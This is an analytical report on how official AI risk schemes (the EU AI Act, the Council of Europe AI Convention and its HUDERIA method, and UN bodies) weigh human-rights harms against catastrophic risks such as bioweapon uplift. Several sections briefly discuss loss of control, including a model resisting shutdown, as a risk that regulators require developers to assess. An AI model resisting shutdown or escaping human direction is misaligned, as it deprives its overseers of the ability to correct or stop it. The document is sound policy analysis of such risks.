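# Human rights and catastrophic safety framings in official AI risk schemes

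## What the two framings are and which bodies use them

Governments and international bodies sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by risk so that the strictest rules apply to those most likely to do serious harm. They do this in two main ways. In a rights-centred scheme, officials look at how an AI system could harm people's legally protected human rights. In a catastrophe-centred scheme, they single out AI that could cause very large, sudden or irreversible harm.

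Official language uses "AI risk" for both a program that ranks job applicants and has learned to mark down women, and a model that could talk an amateur through making a biological weapon, but the two fall under different schemes. The hiring program is a high-risk system under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, so its intended use brings strict duties. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance describes a nearly identical case, a ranking tool that could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. The weapons model has no intended use in hiring, policing or any other area on the Act's high-risk list. The UK's AI Security Institute exists to test models like this, not hiring programs.

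### The five parts of a risk classification

Whatever its wording, a risk classification has to settle five things:

- the object, meaning what officials classify: a use, a finished system, or a model (the trained core that many products can share);
- the harm that counts;
- the measure of severity;
- the threshold above which the rules bite;
- the duty that follows, and who bears it.

The AI Act has rules for both examples, in different chapters. Besides high-risk systems, it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which developers can build into many products. It has a separate category, "systemic risk", for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models.

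| | Tool that ranks job applicants | Model that could help make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system, by its intended purpose | A general-purpose model, whatever its later uses |
| Harm | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (here, discrimination) | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Severity | No number: legislators judged that hiring decisions weigh heavily on people's lives | How far the harm could spread through the products that contain the model |
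| Threshold | A place on the list of high-risk uses, unless the system poses no significant risk | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| Duty | The provider manages the risks and brings what remains down to an acceptable level | The provider tests the model, reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents |

The duties in the hiring column do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

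How a scheme can classify risk depends largely on whether it regulates AI systems or models. Under the Commission's guidance, software that analyses a CV is high-risk when a recruiter uses it to rank people, but not when a candidate uses it to polish an application. Classifying by intended use works well for such software but badly for a model that thousands of companies will adapt to purposes its maker never thought of. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish high-risk systems from systemic risk. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), or the Code, makes the same distinction in its Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and not AI systems.

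### Rights, limits and remedies

Human rights are claims that people hold under law, mainly against states. EU law calls them fundamental rights and lists them in the EU Charter. A few are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, which no emergency or good purpose can override. Many others, including privacy and freedom of expression, are qualified, which means a state may limit them if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. To assess proportionality, a judge asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the gain justifies the harm to the people it affects.

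Whether a harm is lawful depends on the purpose behind it as well as its size. If police use live face recognition at a railway station to find a kidnapped child, they interfere with the privacy of everyone who walks past, but the interference may be lawful. Using the same cameras to catch fare dodgers would probably be unlawful. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find the same logic in the AI Act, which bans systems that infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

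States also have positive obligations, which are duties to actively protect people, including from companies and other private actors. When someone comes to harm, courts decide whether the state breached these duties by looking at whether the authorities knew or should have known of the danger, and what they could reasonably have done about it.

Finally, a person whose rights were violated can claim a remedy, such as a fresh decision or compensation. Compensation can be small. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Remedies suit the rejected job applicant far better than the victims of an engineered pandemic, because they mostly come after the event and require someone who can complain.

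### Capabilities and very unlikely disasters

The vocabulary of the catastrophic safety framing comes mostly from computer science and national security. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. Misuse is a person's use of a capability to cause harm, for example to make a biological weapon.

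Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model, and it can happen without a malicious user. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, it will become a significant risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU Code both already contain provisions on it. Their organisation, Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, complains that policymakers still have no shared understanding of the term.

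Harm that is very unlikely and very large is awkward to grade. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues show how much depends on the word "combination". The obvious reading is expected risk, which multiplies the two for each possible event $E$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

In an invented example, a hiring tool has a 50% chance of causing a harm of severity 100, so its expected risk is 50. A weapons model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm of severity 10 million, so its expected risk is 10. A regulator with a threshold of 20 would regulate the hiring tool but not the weapons model. Many people find that result absurd. One way to avoid it is a severity-first approach, in which the regulator applies a threshold to severity before estimating probability.

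Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act also puts severity first when it protects rights, since it prohibits some practices without weighing how likely the harm is. The reason there is that a grave violation of someone's rights is unacceptable even if it is rare. With AI-assisted biological attacks, the reason is partly that nobody knows the probability, because there is no series of attacks to count. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the figure at zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate, will not. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever method suits them or collect less data.

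Assigning a probability to harm from the hiring tool is also a problem, because the figure depends on which event is chosen. If the tool treats one application in 10,000 unfairly, the risk per application looks tiny, but the chance of at least one unfair result in 100,000 independent applications is above 99.99%.

Because testing for dangerous capabilities is difficult, some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the capabilities that bring systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that threshold. Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) objects to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models at all, because smaller models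 can also do damage that spreads at scale. Under a US executive order of 2026, security agencies instead measure cyber capabilities directly, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. They decide which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified threshold, which outsiders cannot check.

### The bodies

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and devoted to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Court of Human Rights is part of it. In 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law ("the Convention"). The Convention binds states, and it affects most private companies only through what those states do. Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories as of 15 June 2026.

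The European Union's 27 member states all also belong to the Council of Europe. The EU can make law that binds companies directly, such as the AI Act. It had to join the Convention like any other party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026.

United Nations human rights bodies include the Human Rights Council, the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights and the expert committees that monitor the human rights treaties. They interpret rights and make recommendations, but they cannot order a company to withdraw a product.

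The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute lists cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its research priorities, and it gives weight to severe and widespread harm and to threats to national security.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies work with CAISI voluntarily, according to NIST. They often provide models with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. US states also pass AI laws, and California's Senate Bill 53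 imposes duties on developers of frontier models.

Most of these schemes mix the two framings. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include fundamental rights among the things that systemic risk can damage. The definition of a "serious incident" lists a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of fundamental rights law together. Under the Code, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. "Rights-centred" and "catastrophe-centred" therefore describe a scheme's main emphasis, and a single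 law can have one chapter of each kind.

### Conflict, complement or difference of mandate

The two framings could relate in three ways, one of which is conflict. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, part of a symposium on AI and human rights, describes a debate that has shifted from real-world harm to "so-called 'existential risk.'" The digital rights group Access Now (2024) sees several threats to human-rights-centred AI governance. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 policy brief from the think tank GPPi, warns that talk of competitiveness and security could marginalise the Convention's approach.

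These are warnings more than findings, and GPPi's concerns economic rivalry and security in general rather than catastrophic risk specifically. Two kinds of evidence would make the case properly: a duty under one scheme that a state or company cannot fulfil without breaching the other, and a documented case of money, staff or a clause in a draft law going to catastrophic risk at the expense of rights. Research on the two subjects offers only an indirect hint. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to sort more than 3,500 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how they treat the other field. The model put 95.4% under disengagement and only 32 papers under radical confrontation. This suggests that the two groups of researchers mostly ignore each other's work rather than fight over it, though regulators may behave differently.

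Others think the framings complement each other. Volunteers who had collected signatures for a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI replied to critics in TIME that setting present harms against future ones is a "false dichotomy", because both have common causes. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes to build AI safety policy on human rights from the start. The most ambitious version is the legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, that the right to life already obliges states to regulate existential risk from AI. This argument depends on treating the precautionary principle (act before full scientific certainty if waiting could cause irreversible harm) as a general principle of international law, a status that some governments dispute. The broader view that the framings are complementary would be supported by cases in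 which each scheme covers a harm the other misses and a developer can meet both sets of duties at once, ideally with the same tests. Cases that neither scheme covers would count against it.

The remaining explanation, which may account for a good deal, is that the bodies have different mandates, meaning the legal powers and purposes they have been given. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, so it wrote a human rights treaty. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. Article 1 of the AI Act combines the smooth running of the EU's internal market with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act contains both framings. If this explanation is right, a body's classification should change when its mandate changes, even if the technology has not, and bodies with broad mandates should use both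 framings. A body that has the power to deal with both kinds of harm but addresses only one would be evidence against it.

Mandates are political choices, so explaining the two framings by the agencies' mandates may only move the question back to the ministers and legislators who wrote them. Agencies with separate legal purposes can also still come into conflict, for example by competing for the same budget.

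## How the Council of Europe treaty assesses risk to human rights

The Council of Europe adopted the Convention to keep everything people do with AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is an unusual risk classification. It covers any activity in the life of an AI system, and the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists such activities, from planning and data collection through testing and operation to retirement. The relevant harm is an "adverse impact" on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty leaves the measure of severity, and most decisions about thresholds, to governments.

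### What states have to do

The treaty sets out its risk-based approach in Article 1(2), which requires states to take measures that are "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on how severe and probable the adverse impacts are (Council of Europe, 2024). A government can therefore strictly regulate software that flags benefit fraud and leave spam filters alone. The treaty provides no severity scale, cut-off or list of risky systems. A government may not need a new law, since the Council of Europe counts existing legislation, non-binding guidance and court rulings as measures a state can rely on.

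Under Article 3(1), the Convention applies directly to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare office's eligibility software. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the Convention's rules to companies, Ukraine will take other measures but does not specify them, and the EU will apply the rules through the AI Act. The choice may matter less than it seems, because voluntary measures can also satisfy the duty.

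Article 4 obliges states to ensure that activities with AI are consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The drafters did not intend to create new rights, so a judge deciding whether a particular use of AI is lawful must still look to older treaties. Confusingly, they described Article 4 in the explanatory report as an obligation of result, not of means. Read literally, that would put a state in breach whenever an AI system damaged someone's rights, which is further than human rights courts go when they apply positive obligations.

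Articles 14 and 15 require states to ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that the people affected get enough information to contest decisions that a system made or substantially informed. Where a system significantly affects rights, states must also provide procedural safeguards. Suppose a city council's recruitment software ranks an applicant near the bottom. She can complain about the software only if she knows the council used it, and the treaty does little to ensure that she does. States need only "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This may not cover the applicant, because she may never interact with the software that ranks her CV.

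The word "significantly" in Articles 14 and 15 sets a threshold that a case must meet before a remedy is available, and it is unclear who decides whether it does. Under ordinary human rights law, people can claim a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones, and the gravity of the case mainly affects how thorough the procedure must be. People keep their existing claims because the older treaties still apply, but the Convention adds little for those with smaller complaints.

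Article 16, on risk management, is the Convention's closest equivalent to a safety rule. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, considering actual and potential impacts, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025). The Convention itself bans no uses of AI, but states must consider a moratorium or ban on uses they find incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

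### What the drafters took out

The negotiators published four drafts between June 2022 and December 2023. The first, the Zero Draft, was much closer to the AI Act and much stricter than the treaty that states eventually signed.

| | Zero Draft (June 2022) | Final treaty (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Three: significant risk; unacceptable risk, with a ban if no other measure worked; unacceptable risk, with an immediate ban | None |
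| Companies | Direct rules for AI "providers" and "users", public or private | Duties on states, which decide how to deal with companies |
| Affected people | Rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they are dealing with AI | Duties on states to provide remedies and safeguards |
| Public-sector AI | A legal basis, and a prior check that the use is necessary and proportionate | Consistency with existing human rights obligations |
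| Supervision | National authorities with procedures that could lead to a ban | "Effective mechanisms" for oversight |

The risk levels disappeared early. The individual rights and the direct rules for companies lasted until July 2023, when the negotiating committee published a version without them.

The rules for public authorities changed most. The Zero Draft was based on the assumption that any use of AI by a public body interferes with someone's rights, so the body must always justify it. In the next draft, of February 2023, the negotiators narrowed this to AI "substantially informing" a decision. By July they had dropped the requirement, and the final treaty covers systems with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

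Outsiders cannot establish why the committee made these cuts, because the drafting group met in confidence and no state's position is public. Some critics, possibly rightly, blame countries outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, one of eleven non-member states in the talks. Nothing in the drafts suggests that worries about catastrophe led the committee to cut rights provisions. The final treaty has no rules on catastrophic risk, so the negotiators did not trade these provisions for such rules.

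### Duties without tiers

A treaty with no high-risk category does not necessarily protect people less than a law with one, because strict duties for a category give people a reason to keep their systems out of it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI tools that help officials examine asylum claims, but such a tool is exempt from the strict duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Somebody then has to judge what counts as preparatory, and whether the danger to the asylum seeker comes from the tool or from the official who makes the decision. The Convention's general obligations apply to the tool however those questions are answered.

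This argument supports the Convention's breadth better than its strength. The asylum office cannot avoid being covered, but what it must do depends on the government, which may decide that a circular to staff is enough.

For companies in the EU, the AI Act's risk tiers still affect how the Convention applies. In its declaration of 15 May 2026, recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU undertook to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding that other EU law may contribute. A firm whose product falls outside the high-risk category will therefore probably avoid much of what the Convention could have required of it, unless data protection or equality law covers the product.

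The declaration refers to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems, but the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to AI models. It is therefore unclear whether the EU counts those rules as part of how it carries out the Convention. If it does, the EU would be carrying out a rights-centred treaty partly through catastrophe-centred rules.

A more basic weakness is that the treaty does not settle whether it is about risks or harms. Article 1(2) concerns the probability of "adverse impacts", Article 3(1) the "potential to interfere" with rights, and Article 14 the potential to "significantly affect" them. The draft of December 2023 also used the phrases "violations of human rights" and "unlawful harm or damage".

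Interfering with a right is different from violating it. Police who use cameras to scan a station for a kidnapped child interfere with people's privacy, perhaps without violating anyone's rights. A government that grades the system by its interference would put it near the top of a risk scale, because the impact is certain and reaches thousands of people. A government that grades it by the chance of a violation might put it near the bottom. Article 1(2) allows both readings, so two states could reach opposite results about the same system.

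### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention is not yet in force, as far as the records show, and claims that it took effect in 2025 are wrong. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU.

The EU counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member. No EU member state has signed in its own name. Unless more countries sign, the three must come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, among them the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. In April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel reported on their efforts to speed up ratification and adapt their own rules, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).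 Of these, only Moldova would count towards the three.

### HUDERIA step by step

The Council of Europe's method for assessing risk, HUDERIA, is separate from its AI treaty, the Framework Convention. It is guidance that a ministry or a company can use to assess an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe planned in an early draft to annex the method to the treaty. The final version has no legal effect, and users may adapt it, use only parts of it or choose another method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) states that the method is not "a means to implement the Framework Convention".

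The general part is the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which has four elements. The first, the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), is so far the only one with detailed supporting lists. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), an official notice, states that the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, approved these lists on 25 February 2026. In the Council of Europe's formal decision, however, the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them. The lists are lettered A, B, C, E and F. The drafting committee considered a list D but did not include it, according to a footnote in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

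One example in the lists is a regional employment agency that uses AI to filter and rank around 10,000 applicants a year for short public-sector contracts. Under COBRA, the agency's team would start by describing the tool's purpose and data, how much people intervene and who could be affected. The team would then work through risk factors in the tool's setting, design and deployment. This should reveal any discrimination in past hiring data and whether staff understand the tool well enough to overrule it. Next, the team would identify which of seventeen listed areas of concern apply to the tool. The areas suggested for public employment include privacy, equality and labour rights.

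The team grades each possible impact by its probability and its severity, which has three factors:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm is, with attention to people who would suffer it more acutely;
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and for how long, including future and cumulative effects;
- reversibility, meaning how far, and with how much effort, those affected could return to their earlier situation.

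COBRA ends with triage. The team can stop the assessment if it finds no impact on rights, or only impacts that are insignificant or unlikely. It can also decide that the tool is incompatible with human rights and abandon it. The guidance includes "zero questions" for this stage, such as whether AI suits the problem at all and whether existing methods would do better.

If the project continues, the team may move on to the second element, stakeholder engagement. The team decides whom to consult, considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice, and chooses how to consult people. Applicants with disabilities, for example, might point out that the tool penalises career gaps. The third element is the risk and impact assessment, in which the team works out how each harm could occur and grades it again in more depth.

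The last element is the mitigation plan, which has four options in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected to where they were, or compensate them. The agency could avoid one source of bias by not training the tool on old hiring decisions, and reduce what remains by having staff check rejections. A fresh decision would restore a wrongly rejected applicant's chances, and paying the applicant would be the least preferred option. The team repeats the assessment as the tool or its surroundings change.

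HUDERIA does not provide a rule for combining severity with probability. Users may calculate a score, draw up a matrix or write their own rules. A Council of Europe committee commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The version that David Leslie and colleagues produced in 2022 included a scoring formula and a "catastrophic" level of severity. The adopted method has neither the formula nor any named levels.

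There are good reasons to distrust a formula that turns people's rights into points. But without one, the result depends on choices that an outsider may never see. In an invented example, two teams score scale, scope, irreversibility and probability from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst:

| | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Probability | Sum | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| National benefits system | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 72 |
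| Model that could help make a biological weapon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 64 |

The team that adds the scores ranks the weapons model first, while the team that multiplies them ranks the benefits system first, and both have followed HUDERIA correctly. A company that wants to avoid dealing with one of the two risks could therefore choose the method that ranks that risk lower.

### A dangerous model under HUDERIA

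HUDERIA's severity factors apply well to an engineered pandemic. It would kill people, it could spread across the world, and the deaths would be irreversible. Getting an assessment team to think of a pandemic in the first place is harder than rating its severity.

A team assessing a general-purpose model would find some relevant prompts in COBRA. One concerns malicious actors who might misuse the system. Another, on repurposing, mentions "dual-use" and "capability escalation", but the Council of Europe gives a mild example of face-verification software being used to identify petty criminals at a concert.

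The COBRA prompts closest to loss of control concern highly autonomous systems and built-in limits to stop a system "from autonomously exceeding its intended scope". These are mostly about keeping a person in charge of decisions that affect someone's rights. COBRA has no item on whether a model could help make a weapon or resist a shutdown, and it does not require the team to test for either. The EU's Code does require providers to assess both dangers.

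The list of sectors is not much help. A model developer who looked under "information technology and networks" would find privacy, equality, free expression, property, education, culture and children among the areas of concern, but not physical integrity, which includes the right to life. The maker of a protein design tool would find physical integrity under "biomedical applications, life sciences". The lists are only illustrative, so a team could add what is missing, but only if it already knew about the danger.

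Even then, a team could drop the pandemic at triage. The Council of Europe allows a team to stop when the impacts it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely", and an AI-assisted pandemic might well count as unlikely. Teams using HUDERIA may put severity first, but they do not have to.

Some dangerous models would fall outside the Convention before any HUDERIA assessment began. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A weapons-capable model that stays inside a laboratory is therefore probably outside the treaty, though it might be covered if a test could affect people outside the building. States also need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Article 16 is also poorly suited to a weapons-capable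 model because it deals with banning uses, while the worry is what the model can do, whoever uses it.

The treaty's drafters knew about the catastrophic safety framing. They took inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, and they expected AI to bring challenges that nobody could yet foresee. Even so, the Council of Europe says the treaty's purpose is confined to "questions pertaining to the mandate of the Council of Europe". In the preamble, the drafters only encouraged states to consider wider risks, including those to health and the environment. The committee that has since taken over the work discussed its future priorities in April 2026. The Council of Europe's draft report of that meeting includes neurotechnology, AI companions, quantum technologies and autonomous tools among the topics of particular interest, but not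 biological weapons.

All this fits the view that the two framings come from different mandates, and here the drafters gave the mandate as their reason for limiting the treaty. But the mandate does not explain everything, because the right to life falls within the Council of Europe's mandate, and COBRA already lists the European human rights convention's article on it among the relevant provisions. The committee could therefore have added a question about weapons without exceeding its powers.

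## How United Nations bodies classify AI risk

The United Nations has no single classification of AI risk. Its human rights office relies on principles that were written for companies before today's AI existed and that give priority to the gravest harms. Since 2025 the General Assembly has also had a scientific panel and a forum for governments, which deal with both human rights and loss of control.

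### Severity before probability

The Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) as a common standard for every industry. The principles cover states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. They are not binding, though some countries, such as France, have written parts of them into law.

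A company that follows the Principles carries out human rights due diligence. It looks for ways its business could harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to repair. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects or will affect (scope) and any limits on restoring them to a situation at least as good as before (irremediability).

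A harm can be severe on one of these counts alone. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA uses almost the same factors but lets users decide how much probability matters. The Guiding Principles are firmer, and the United Nations (2012) explains in an interpretive guide that severity is the predominant factor in human rights risk. Probability can help a company decide what to do first, but a low probability is not enough reason to delay addressing a severe harm.

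Suppose an AI company lists four possible harms. The figures for deepfakes and suicides come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the expert group the General Assembly set up. The grading is only an illustration.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking of job applicants | Serious | Possibly thousands of applicants | Largely, with a fresh decision or compensation |
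| Sexualised deepfakes of children | Very grave | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries | Only partly, because copies keep circulating |
| Chatbot that encourages a user's suicide | Death | Some documented deaths | No |
| Engineered pandemic made with AI help | Death | Possibly millions of people | No |

Under the severity test, the pandemic ranks first, and nobody has to estimate its probability. A regulator who multiplied probability by severity could easily have ranked it below the hiring tool. The severity test also places the deepfakes and the suicides well above the hiring tool, so it does not simply favour catastrophic risks over harms to individuals.

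### The limits of the severity test

Under Principle 24, a company should address the most severe harms it has found first, but the principle sets no threshold for severity. Each company ranks its harms only against each other, so the worst harm on a payroll software firm's list may be milder than the tenth worst on an AI laboratory's. A regulator could not use such lists to decide which companies or models need strict rules.

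The Principles also set no minimum probability. Taken literally, this means anyone who can describe a terrible enough event could put it at the top of the list, however far-fetched it is. A defender could reply that the company has to address its other harms too, so the order matters only when staff or money are short. That is a reasonable answer for a rich laboratory, but a small firm needs some test of plausibility, which brings back the probability estimates that the severity test was supposed to make less important.

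The scope of a harm includes people it will affect later, such as those who fall ill years after a chemical leak, but it may not include people who would never be born because of extinction. Some philosophers consider their absence the worst thing about extinction. Counting them would hardly change the ranking, since the death of everyone alive would already come first.

### Generative AI, right by right

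The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project. In 2023 the project's staff published a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. They organised it by right. Under each one they listed the relevant human rights provisions and gave examples of how generative AI could cause harm:

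- Under privacy, developers may train models on personal data collected from the web, and the models may later reveal it.
- Under equality and non-discrimination, models may reproduce stereotypes from their training data.
- Under the rights of the child, offenders may use image generators to make sexual abuse material.

The same image generator can be classified under several rights. A member of the office's staff said in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, that the risks also depend on the type of tool, the sector and the state of the rule of law in a country. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the B-Tech project covers suppliers of AI knowledge and resources as well as developers and users. Neither a laboratory nor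 a recruiter who uses its model can pass all the responsibility to the other.

B-Tech did not rank the taxonomy's entries by severity, though. A model that could help make a biological weapon would belong under freedom from physical and psychological harm, the same heading as online abuse. Loss of control has no heading of its own because the headings are rights, not capabilities. A company would have to apply the severity test itself to identify which of these dangers could kill millions of people.

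The Guiding Principles would give a catastrophic risk top priority, but they rely on the company to identify it. The human rights office can do little to help, because it has no power to demand access to a model or test it. Outsiders can find problems with a hiring tool without such access, because rejected applicants complain and researchers compare results for men and women. But evidence that a model can design a pathogen may exist only inside the company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share.

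B-Tech and the consultancy BSR launched work in Geneva on 8 July 2026 to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). This could bring human rights assessments closer to the engineers who test what a model can do, but it would not give the office any way to check the test results.

### What governments have agreed

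In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, without a vote. In the resolution, which the United States proposed, governments called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The first condition resembles a ban on certain uses, and the second is a threshold, though the Assembly did not define "undue".

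Catastrophe is a minor theme in the resolution. Governments acknowledged that misuse of AI could increase the risk of accidents and the threat from malicious actors. They encouraged testing before deployment but did not create a category for very capable models.

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, comes closer to grading AI systems by the risk they pose to human rights. In resolution 53/29 of 2023, it linked the transparency of AI systems to their different levels of human rights risk, but did not define those levels. The Council adopted another resolution on new digital technologies and human rights in 2025.

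In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called the first universal agreement on AI governance. They committed to a risk-based approach to AI and asked technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence. In a passage quoted by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they also undertook to identify risks and ensure human oversight of technology in ways that advance "the full enjoyment of human rights". Human oversight, a central concern of the catastrophic safety framing, is therefore partly a means of protecting rights in the Compact. Because the Compact has no severity scale, it does not help governments weigh a risk to privacy against a risk of disaster.

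### The High Commissioner and extreme risk

Two High Commissioners for Human Rights have proposed strict controls on AI, mostly because of harms that were already happening. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, until governments have adequate safeguards. She also called for a ban on AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and said legal requirements should be stricter where the risk to human rights is higher. Unlike campaigners who ask for pauses because they fear extinction, Bachelet was concerned about uses such as live face recognition in public places.

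In a July 2023 speech, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, compared regulation based only on risk, which relies heavily on developers to assess themselves, with regulation that builds human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. He preferred the second and stressed that AI was already doing harm. In November 2025 he warned that AI without safeguards could become a modern Frankenstein's monster. He described threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, rather than the loss of control that the image of the monster suggests.

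Türk's complaint about self-assessment applies equally to catastrophic risk, so the two framings support the same view of who should assess risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made a similar point in 2026, reporting that leading developers restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds but define those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

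### A scientific panel without regulatory powers

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, describes the resolution as a compromise. China wanted states to lead, many developing countries wanted access to AI and a say in its rules, and the EU wanted risk-based regulation. The United States preferred arrangements with chosen allies.

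The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess published evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Their work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so they can tell governments that a danger exists but cannot set a threshold or impose a duty.

The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters, so the Panel leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The Panel could study a terrorist group's use of a model to make a pathogen, but not an army's use of the same model for the same purpose. The danger is the same in both cases, so the difference in classification comes from the Panel's mandate.

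The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The preliminary findings fall into seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
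7. management, governance and reliability

This list divides AI risk roughly by academic field. Human rights and large-scale danger each get about one domain, and neither organises the list as a whole. The Panel does not rank harms across the domains, so a reader cannot tell whether it considers a wave of deepfakes worse than an attack on a power grid.

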